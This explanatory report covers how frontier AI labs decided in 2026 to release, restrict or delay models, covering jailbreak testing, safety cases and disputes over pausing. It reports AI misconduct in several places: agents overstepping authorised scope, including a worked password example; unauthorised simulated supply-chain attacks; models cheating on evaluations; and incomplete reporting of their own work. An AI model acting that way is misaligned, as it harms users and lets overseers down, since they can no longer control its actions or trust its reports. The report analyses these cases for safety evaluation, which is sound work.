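If 0.3% of all possible attacks worked on a model, 1,000 random ones would all fail only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no successes can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% work. But Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations of their techniques, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Even if the random attacks were a fair sample, a model that resisted all of them could still have a very large number of jailbreaks that an attacker could find with more searching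 or better judgement.

The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. This is a serious omission for judging whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker, since AISI announced in February 2026 that it had an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues call their test a minimal standard and say that passing it doesn't guarantee security. The test is best at identifying companies that have not adopted known protections.

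A count of jailbreaks also doesn't measure how much each one helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a common scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores four factors from zero to three, much the same factors as in Anthropic's earlier draft. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware.

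### What government testers found

Expert testers at outside institutes can work with inside information that participants in a public challenge don't get. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of their protections, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Few real attackers would have all this, so AISI may find a jailbreak sooner than a criminal would. That is useful for repairs, but it means AISI's times may underestimate the effort a criminal would need.

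AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that jailbreaking one model for certain kinds of malicious request took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly describes the effort increasing from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

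The gains were also uneven within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's results, reports that breaking one model's protections took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and much less for other harmful requests. The speaker credits the improvement to companies' investment in classifiers and training, not to greater capability. A company can't assume that its next model will resist attacks better just because it is more capable, or that safeguards that work well for biological requests will work as well for requests about cyberattacks.

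AISI's 2026 results for cyberattacks show that two tests of the same model can give very different results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that what appears to be the same test took about six hours. In July, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then, or their standard attacks may have missed it. Either way, a reader who saw only the July result would have thought the model safer than its history suggested.

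AISI, however, has limited time and roughly 100 employees, and developers decide how much access it gets. It also tells companies what it finds so that they can fix it. A published failure may therefore already have been fixed, and a later pass may apply only to the repaired version. A test report is much more useful if it gives the date, the version tested, the hours spent and the access the testers had.

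### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Some of the most alarming results come from testing models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI explained that AISI switched off the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests to measure what the model itself could do. Such a test shows how much damage is possible if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights, but not how hard it is for a customer to get help with a cyberattack from the public product.

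The difference matters for AISI's hardest test so far, an attack on a simulated company network that took five months to build. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed the attack without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and half its runs took less than about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

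Neither model had the guardrails of the public versions, and the simulated company had no staff defending it. AISI still regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. For a company deciding on release, the results mean that a successful jailbreak would give an attacker a great deal of capability, so the safeguards have to be stronger. The tests did not measure whether the existing safeguards are strong enough.

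In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence of how the model behaves, but not of how often the public product's safeguards would stop such attacks. A company needs to measure both, because if it tests only the product with safeguards, it may never learn how much safety depends on them.

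### Making the case for release

In a safety case, a company explains why it thinks it can release a model, which test results alone don't show. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context, so a case for a chatbot that only writes text doesn't justify giving the same model control of a computer.

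*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing and deploying a model. To support a release decision, a safety case has to identify the harm and the attacker, present evidence that the safeguards work against that attacker, estimate the remaining risk, and set conditions for withdrawing the model. If any of these is missing, the others are much less useful. For example, blocking 99% of attacks can't justify a release if the company hasn't decided which attackers it needs to stop.

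Anthropic's safeguards report on Opus 4 is one of the more detailed published examples. It contains most of what a safety case needs, but the last part is weak.

| What the case should contain | What Anthropic published | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | People with basic technical training use the model to make or deploy weapons of mass destruction. | The detailed threat models are confidential. |
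| Attacker | Someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, probably using a public jailbreak. | Much less assurance against people who need only brief help. |
| Evidence | The public challenge, automated tests, bounties and the trial with 24 people. | The challenge tested earlier classifiers. |
| Remaining risk | An effective public jailbreak on no more than 10 to 20% of days, and six other routes that Anthropic considers unlikely. | No estimate of how likely an actual attack is. |
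| Conditions for withdrawal | Warning signs that lead to an investigation and corrective action within 30 days. | No result that would require Anthropic to withdraw the model. |

The case's greatest strength is its review of the ways its conclusion could be wrong. Anthropic considers attackers who find a jailbreak themselves, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's access, steal the weights, or ask apparently harmless questions. It gives reasons for thinking each unlikely, so a critic can dispute a particular reason instead of the general claim that the model is safe.

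The conditions for withdrawing the model are much less definite. Anthropic promised to reassess the case at least once a year and to watch for changes such as leaked credentials, new threats and widely available jailbreaks. But the responses it lists, including stronger classifiers and larger bounties, are examples rather than commitments, and none involves taking the model offline. If Anthropic's own forecast was that effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than 20% of days, a good start would have been to promise to restrict access if they were available on more than six days in any 30.

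Safety cases can also cover the period before release, as in OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require them for frontier reinforcement learning runs. The same five parts apply, but some change. During training, the model itself may be the source of harm, so the evidence has to show that the company can contain the model and would notice if it misbehaved. Withdrawal means stopping the run. Under such a requirement, the company stops by default if it can't complete the safety case, which is stronger than anything in the Opus 4 report. But the model keeps changing during the run, so evidence from last week's version may no longer apply.

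Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that few developers had adopted safety cases and that experts disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI. They also cite research showing that even leading companies often lack a way to connect real incidents to their safety documents. Without that connection, a company could keep relying on a safety argument that events had already disproved.

### How much testing can establish

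A decision to release a model requires good evidence that the risk is below an acceptable limit. No amount of testing can prove a model safe, since the next attack might always succeed, but companies and regulators also approve aircraft and drugs without such proof.

Testing can sometimes provide evidence that a model's safeguards are enough. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, and they are representative of the attacks the model will face, a company can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed. When every attack fails, the upper limit on the success rate at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of attacks tested. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million would succeed, the company would need to test about three million attacks and see them all fail.

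Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. Suppose 100 serious attackers try to misuse a model each year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. On average, one would succeed every ten years. A company might accept that rate for a fraud that costs a few thousand dollars, but nobody should accept it for a weapon that could kill millions. For the worst harms, the acceptable success rate may be too low to confirm with any practical number of tests.

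The calculation also fails if the tests don't resemble real attacks. Attackers choose the methods most likely to work and may discover new ones after the company finishes testing. The model may also behave differently in a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to trust. Running more tests of the same kind would produce a more precise number but wouldn't correct either problem.

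Even Anthropic's detailed case for Opus 4 didn't quantify the risk. The company said nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons, so it relied on a qualitative judgement that its safeguards put significant obstacles in an attacker's way. That judgement may be a reasonable basis for releasing a model that gives attackers limited help, but it becomes harder to defend as the model's abilities grow, because the same safeguards then protect against a greater harm. If a company can't show that the remaining risk is low enough, it has to reduce what the model can do or limit who can use it.

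## Choosing to release, restrict or hold back a model

Developers that could not yet justify a general release have announced several delays since 2019, for quite different reasons.

| Model | What the company delayed | Reason it gave | Who kept access | Condition for going ahead | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | Publication of the full-size model | People might use it to mass-produce deceptive text | Anyone could download smaller versions | No fixed test; OpenAI watched for misuse | OpenAI published the full model that November |
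| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | General release | Strong hacking ability and unfinished safeguards | Selected organisations, for defensive work | Working cyber safeguards | Fable 5, with similar abilities and stricter safeguards, came out on 9 June |
| Meta's Muse (2026) | Launch | Safety and security concerns | Not reported | Not reported | Meta's chief executive cited the delay in September as evidence of caution |
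| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | Some internal work, then public access to its full cyber abilities | Possible, later confirmed, Critical ability in cybersecurity | A few organisations first; a small group of testers for the full cyber abilities | Stronger controls and safeguards | Rollout began on 3 September |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Release planned for October | It did not stay reliably within its authorised scope | Customers kept GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own bar for safety and alignment | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November |
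| Anthropic's new frontier models (November 2026) | General release | Misuse classifiers below the necessary standard | Customers kept existing models | Better classifiers, with no date | No resumption reported by 3 December |
| Anthropic's next-generation model (November 2026) | Start of pretraining | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | Nobody, since the model doesn't exist yet | Satisfactory progress by January | Still planned for January on 3 December |

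It is still unclear whether OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was worthwhile. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It then released two larger versions before publishing the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The worry may have been exaggerated, or the slow release may have given people time to adjust. Other researchers had built a comparable model by August, so withholding the full model was becoming less protective.

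Meta has disclosed much less. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Outsiders can't assess a delay without knowing how long it lasted or which test results led the company to end it.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of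 organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical label. The company's framework requires sufficient safeguards at that level, and OpenAI concluded that it had them. Outsiders had two days between the designation and the first release to question that conclusion, too little time for an in-depth independent test.

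### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Defenders need a head start because repairing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. Attackers can strike once they know how to use a flaw, but defenders have to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and distribute it, and then users have to install it. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers are likely to have the advantage at first, even if defenders benefit more in the long run.

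Suppose a model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair 5% of the remaining ones each week. After 17 weeks, they will have repaired about 5,800. Another 17 weeks would add only about 2,400. Defenders repair the most flaws in the early weeks of a head start, so the case for extending it weakens over time. A company running such a programme could track the real numbers. It should count the repairs that users have installed, because publishing a fix also helps attackers work out where the flaw was.

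In an October post on X, covered in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February but let only a few partners use it, for defence, because its cyber safeguards weren't ready. The company released a public version in June, with the safeguards in place. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, adds that Amodei said the four-month delay helped many companies prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities.

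Anthropic had two reasons to wait. Its safeguards were unfinished and software flaws were still unrepaired, and one problem could have been solved before the other. According to Amodei, the delay ended when the safeguards were ready. How long a head start defenders got therefore depended on how fast Anthropic could build classifiers rather than on how many flaws its partners had fixed.

The delay was probably shorter than four months, because Anthropic would have needed some of that time to test the model anyway. The delay is the time between the date Anthropic would have chosen to launch without these concerns and the actual launch date, and only Anthropic can estimate the first date.

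Limited access also fails if the wrong people get in. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical personal newsletter, notes that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Such a breach gives potential attackers the model while most defenders are still waiting for it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the trade-off with persistence

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell slightly short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in telling users what kind of work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task becomes difficult). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

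An agent updating a company's software may find that it can't open a folder. It could look for the information somewhere it has permission to look, ask the user, or use a password it came across earlier. A lazy agent gives up without looking elsewhere, while an overreaching agent uses the password. Training that rewards finished tasks teaches a model to get past obstacles, even though some are there to stop it.

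Suppose an agent meets 1,000 obstacles. It has a legitimate way around 900 of them and should stop and ask about the other 100.

| Version | Legitimate ways round found, out of 900 | Unauthorised actions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 720 | 2 |
| Persistent | 855 | 10 |

The persistent version gets past 135 more obstacles legitimately but also takes eight more unauthorised actions. A customer might accept that if the agent only reads the wrong folder, but not if it breaks into another company's systems. At a million obstacles a day, ten unauthorised actions per 1,000 obstacles would add up to 10,000 a day.

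Developers can sometimes reduce unauthorised actions and also get a model to complete more legitimate work. Making the model more cautious across the board won't do this, because it will also abandon more legitimate tasks. But a model that is better at telling a technical fault from a deliberate restriction can be both more persistent and safer. To show that it has solved the problem, a company would have to report fewer unauthorised actions without a large drop in legitimate work.

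Poor reporting makes overreach more harmful. A user who learns that an agent used somebody's password can change it and check for damage. If the agent's summary leaves this out, the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

By Thanksgiving OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (thezvi, *AI #196*). The release doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the problem. Results from the same scope tests on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would be much better evidence. They would also show whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than the model customers already had, or whether OpenAI had raised its standard after the summer's break-ins.

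Axios reported on 1 September that Anthropic had responded to unauthorised actions at an earlier stage by pausing some training, even though the company had previously said that following its safety guardrails would make a pause unnecessary.

### Anthropic's two decisions in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei explained the pause in general releases until misuse classifiers improve, and the separate delay to pretraining, which is meant to improve security and alignment.

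Which stage of development to delay depends on which safeguard is weak. Weak classifiers are a reason to delay release but not pretraining, while weak protection against theft is a reason not to create the weights yet.

Anthropic might start pretraining in January while general releases remain on hold, or release a finished model before pretraining begins, so a headline saying that it has "resumed" would be ambiguous. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that on 3 December Rojas still gave January as the start of pretraining, though Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

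It is also unclear when the release pause began and which models it covers, because Amodei specifies neither in the passage Johnson quotes. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei described the pause as recent three weeks later, so it may have begun after that launch or may not apply to updates of existing products.

Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay before 30 November. Tech Trenches found it in the S-1, the document Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. It made that decision before its stock market debut on 19 November, though most of the public heard about it afterwards.

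Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But a six-week delay to pretraining may delay the finished model by less, because researchers can keep improving their algorithms and data in the meantime, and a better starting point may save time later. Anthropic is less likely to make up the time because it has moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

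### What would justify each delay

Companies give five main kinds of reason for waiting. Each requires different evidence, and each implies a different end to the delay.

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would support it | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing misuse safeguards | Anthropic's paused releases | Testers get seriously dangerous help at a cost real attackers could afford | The improved safeguards meet a stated standard in new tests |
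| Time for defenders | Mythos Preview | The model finds serious flaws that existing tools miss, and defenders are repairing them | A date set in advance, or a marked fall in useful repairs |
| Unreliable behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra | The model takes unauthorised actions in realistic tasks | Such actions fall below a set limit while the model remains useful |
| Weak security | Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Testers reach the weights, or planned protections are unfinished | The protections are working and withstand a test by attackers of a stated strength |
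| Uncertain ability | GPT-6 Astra in early August | The results are consistent with both a safe model and a dangerous one | A better test, or safeguards strong enough for the worse possibility |

Of the reasons for holding back a model, uncertainty is the easiest to misuse, because some doubt about a new model always remains. A company that cites uncertainty should name the unanswered question, the test that could answer it and the date by which it expects a result. Otherwise it could hold the model back indefinitely for commercial reasons, or release it whenever a competitor launches something.

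A fixed release date works best when a company is holding back a model to give defenders a head start. Defenders can plan around a date, and they will probably never repair everything, so the company can't wait until they do. A fixed date works less well when the company is waiting for safeguards, since a classifier that fails its tests in December may still fail them in January. In that case, the company should commit to releasing the model only once the safeguards pass their tests, and give a date only as an estimate.

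The reason for holding back a new model can also apply to one already on sale. Anthropic found its classifiers inadequate for models more capable than Fable 5.2, but they may still be adequate for Fable 5.2 itself. If the paused models are only slightly more capable, the company should explain why the same classifiers are good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for them. It could show that the new models give attackers help that Fable 5.2 can't, or that the classifiers catch fewer attacks on the new models.

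A company's reason for holding back a model may change during the delay. It might first wait for better classifiers, then keep holding the model back after they are finished because testers have found unreliable behaviour. The longer delay can be justified, but the company should announce the new reason and the evidence for it. If it keeps citing the old one, outsiders can't tell whether it is responding to test results or simply prefers to wait.

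### The charge that delay is marketing

Critics suspect that companies announce delays to advertise their products. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is extraordinarily capable, and few people can check the claim while the model is unavailable. Limited access can also support a high price, because customers may pay extra for something their competitors can't get. Anthropic charged more for Mythos than for its generally available models.

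The announcements may also help with raising money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares. It was telling investors about a possible market worth $30 trillion. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of that essay, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

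The newsletter Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case. It starts in 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and Amodei led the research team that had built it. In 2026, a warning about AI building itself came out three days after Anthropic's confidential IPO filing, the September essay came ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and the November essay came 11 days after the stock market debut. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

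The timing of the warnings is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial milestones. There were at least seven between June and November 2026: the confidential filing on 1 June, Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the public filing on 26 October, Fable 5.2 on 9 November and the debut on 19 November. About 61% of the days in those six months fell within 11 days of at least one of these events. If three warnings were published on random days, all three would fall that close to an event about 22% of the time.

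The share price is also hard to interpret. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, and they were up 15.9% by the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). For a company worth around $1.3 trillion, that is roughly $200 billion. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. The wider market had also just fallen sharply.

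To estimate the essay's effect, an analyst would compare the rise in Anthropic's share price with that of similar companies and of other shares MSCI added on the same day. Suppose AI companies rose by 6% on average and index buying usually adds another 4%. About six percentage points of the 15.9% would then remain, and the essay would be only one possible explanation. A large effect would suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, but it would not show that Amodei had published the essay to raise the price.

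Rules modelled on Anthropic's own practices could also favour established companies. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests, embedded evaluators and waiting periods, while a challenger with far less money would pay much the same. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the law Amodei wants would cover only developers at or near the frontier. A challenger would therefore face these costs just as it became a serious competitor.

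In reply, Anthropic can point to what it has given up. Amodei said that holding back Mythos probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Because false statements there carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The evidence that Anthropic gave something up is stronger for Mythos, which customers could have been buying, than for a pretraining run whose original date no outsider saw.

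Some critics acknowledge these costs but think they are small beside everything else Anthropic does. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei wrote his October post in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety critic. Calvin had pointed to half a trillion dollars of computing deals, a secret effort to design chips and quiet changes to safety commitments as signs that Anthropic mainly wants to be the first to build superintelligence. thezvi takes a middle position, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

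Rivals have also endorsed caution. Alberto writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. Their support is weak evidence that the danger is more than a sales pitch for Claude. They have little reason to help sell Claude, but they might benefit from looking responsible or from rules that burden newcomers. A costly delay by a rival, such as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence.

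That decision is also poor advertising. Calling a model "too good at hacking" may impress a customer, but saying it "doesn't reliably stay within its authority" is embarrassing for a product meant to work unsupervised. Anthropic's statement that its classifiers are not good enough is similarly unflattering. The marketing charge is therefore much more plausible for Mythos Preview and GPT-2 than for the delays of late 2026.

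A company accused of exaggerating a model's danger can best respond with evidence that others can check. Once software makers have repaired the flaws a model found, they can publish the details, and independent experts can judge whether older tools would have found them too. An outside institute can test an unreleased model, or compare old and new safeguards. These checks can show whether the danger was real, though they can't reveal the company's motives.

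Amodei argues that responsible practices should bring commercial benefits. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company with good practices attracts recruits, customers and favourable coverage, and competitors copy those practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. If this works as he describes, a justified delay may also be good for business. Profiting from a delay therefore doesn't prove that the delay was insincere, but a company that profits from its reputation for caution should give the public more than its own assurances.

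### What waiting costs users and defenders

Holding back a useful model also does harm. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, every delay will harm some patients, although nobody will be able to identify them.

How much users lose when a company delays a model depends on what they can use in the meantime. Anthropic's existing models stayed available during its pauses, so customers missed only the new models' improvements. That loss might be small for someone drafting letters and large for a scientist whose problem only the new model can solve. The benefit of waiting is preventing the harm attackers could do with the new model beyond what they can do with tools they already have.

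As with other precautions, the company has to compare the expected harm with the burden on users. If the weekly harm and the weekly benefit are both constant, the length of the delay doesn't affect whether waiting is right, because the total harm avoided and the total benefit lost grow in proportion.

Suppose a new model would bring 20 million users an extra benefit worth 50 cents each per week, or $10 million in total. It would also add a one-in-1,000 chance each week of an attack that causes $20 billion of damage, an expected harm of $20 million. General release would then cost society a net $10 million a week, so holding the model back would be better. Limited access would be better still if the company could give the model to a small group that would receive 30% of the benefit while creating only 1% of the risk, because the net gain would be $2.8 million a week.

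These figures are invented, and the calculation treats a small but certain benefit and a remote catastrophe as interchangeable, an assumption many people would reject when lives are at stake. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that a company choosing between general release and complete secrecy may be overlooking a better option.

Limited access is hardest on defenders outside the chosen group. A hospital, a small software company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have as much to repair as a large technology company, but fewer people to do it. Attackers who have read about the flaws others are fixing may turn to these weaker targets. A high price makes this worse by excluding many of the defenders who most need help.

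A company can reduce this drawback by choosing partners according to how many people depend on their software, and by subsidising those who can't pay. It can also have a well-equipped partner look for flaws in software that others maintain and report them to the maintainers. The maintainers would still need time and money for repairs, since a volunteer given a list of 500 flaws might be able to fix only two a week.

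Once attackers have a comparable tool, whether through a leak, a published model or a competitor's release, holding a model back prevents much less harm but still stops defenders without access from using it. A company that delayed a model to give defenders time should therefore review that decision as soon as this happens. It might need to widen access for defenders quickly while still blocking the most dangerous requests from everyone else.

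The drawbacks of delaying pretraining appear later and are less visible. If Anthropic starts training in January instead of December, no customer loses a product in December, but if the finished model arrives six weeks later, so do its benefits. But theft of the weights would be permanent, while a company can usually make up at least part of a six-week delay. Such a delay is therefore easier to defend when the security work is specific and nearly finished than when the company only hopes more time will help.

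## What developers owe, and whether one should wait when rivals do not

A company that delays a model when its rivals don't may lose customers, staff and influence to them. Executives disagree about what such a company owes the public and who should step in if it falls short.

### What executives say

Amodei thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Developers therefore owe the public careful training, strong safeguards and detailed reports on the dangers. He wants responsible companies to set an example and governments to require good practice from everyone.

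In September Amodei added that every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. He feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also support pacing. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman has since called for common limits on AI development.

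Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relies on customers and lawsuits to punish unsafe products. This works best when the person harmed is also the buyer. A firm whose AI agent deletes its files can sue the supplier and switch to another. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and running in an internal test, so no buyer could have protected Hugging Face by choosing a safer product. Lawsuits also come too late to undo a catastrophe.

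Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, and thinks a company should stop when it doubts that its product is safe. Taken at face value, his rule is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because it makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But the company still decides how much doubt is enough to make it stop. Aviation safety is both an engineering and a legal problem, since engineers design the aircraft and regulators decide whether it may carry passengers.

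David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, would let the companies manage the risks. They know their models best, which is a good reason to give them most of the work but a weaker reason to give them the final say, since each may conclude that it would lose too much by waiting while the others continue.

### What employees add

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase in September, and his essay that month links to a website of that name. The letter may have influenced him, but he said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do.

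David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, criticised company culture in *The Atlantic*. Culture matters to any approach that leaves decisions with the company. Huang's rule, for example, works only if engineers can raise doubts and managers will act on them when a launch is near. The staff who told Axios of their fears about unreleased models spoke anonymously, which suggests that at least some of them expected speaking openly to harm them in some way.

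Employees also have bargaining power because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei's strategy for improving the industry depends partly on those researchers choosing to work for more responsible developers.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because this would then add little to the overall risk. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

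In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which GovAI calls the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others moved ahead without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new policy goes well beyond the old exception, which applied when a rival went first. The new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

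Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay do not cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a less careful rival is close behind.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promises, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any change is bad, and argues that companies shouldn't be afraid to admit mistakes. He has a point, since keeping a bad rule to protect a company's reputation doesn't make anyone safer.

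Many critics accepted that the old rule was unworkable but still thought Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". He had asked because he thought the company had broken an earlier promise not to push forward what AI could do. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment.

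Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he had recommended escape clauses in his earlier writing on such commitments. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly defended the old policy, said he had claimed only that it stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, not that Anthropic would never change it.

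Habryka convincingly answers that a company that can drop a condition whenever it becomes inconvenient has described its plans but hasn't committed itself to much. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. But it had gained trust from people who took the word "commitment" literally, and it can't expect them to take its next commitment the same way.

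### Whether rivals would take the lead

Anthropic's argument against waiting alone could still be right, whatever the company had promised, but it requires more than Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic's models create a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and its rivals' models together create a five-in-1,000 chance. If Anthropic stopped and nothing else changed, the total would fall from six in 1,000 to five. Stopping would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from rivals by more than a fifth, perhaps because they took over Anthropic's customers or lost a reason to behave well.

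The first question is whether waiting would let rivals get ahead. Amodei says leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that stopped for a year would almost certainly lose its lead. A wait of a few weeks is less likely to let rivals overtake it, particularly if the company is in front.

The effect of waiting also depends on what the company delays. If it withholds a finished model from the public, it loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model and working on the next one. If it delays pretraining, it is more likely to lose its technical lead. Anthropic's argument is therefore a stronger reason to continue training than to release a model with weak safeguards.

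Rivals sometimes pause too, so a developer that paused in 2026 was not the only one. That year OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed Muse. These companies were mostly responding to problems with their own models, so their delays don't show that they would wait because Anthropic did. By late November, OpenAI was selling a newer model while Anthropic's general releases were on hold.

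Amodei also worries about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. A US company that waits alone has only a few months before another US company passes it. If all the leading US companies waited together, they would have perhaps twice as long or more before a Chinese developer caught up. That assumes nobody steals their weights and that Amodei's estimate of a six- to 12-month gap, reported by Mathur, is right. The extra time is a good argument for coordination, but it doesn't show that any one company is right to carry on without it.

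### Whether staying at the frontier improves rivals

Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by Lawfare. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. The bet can succeed only if Anthropic's presence there changes what the others do.

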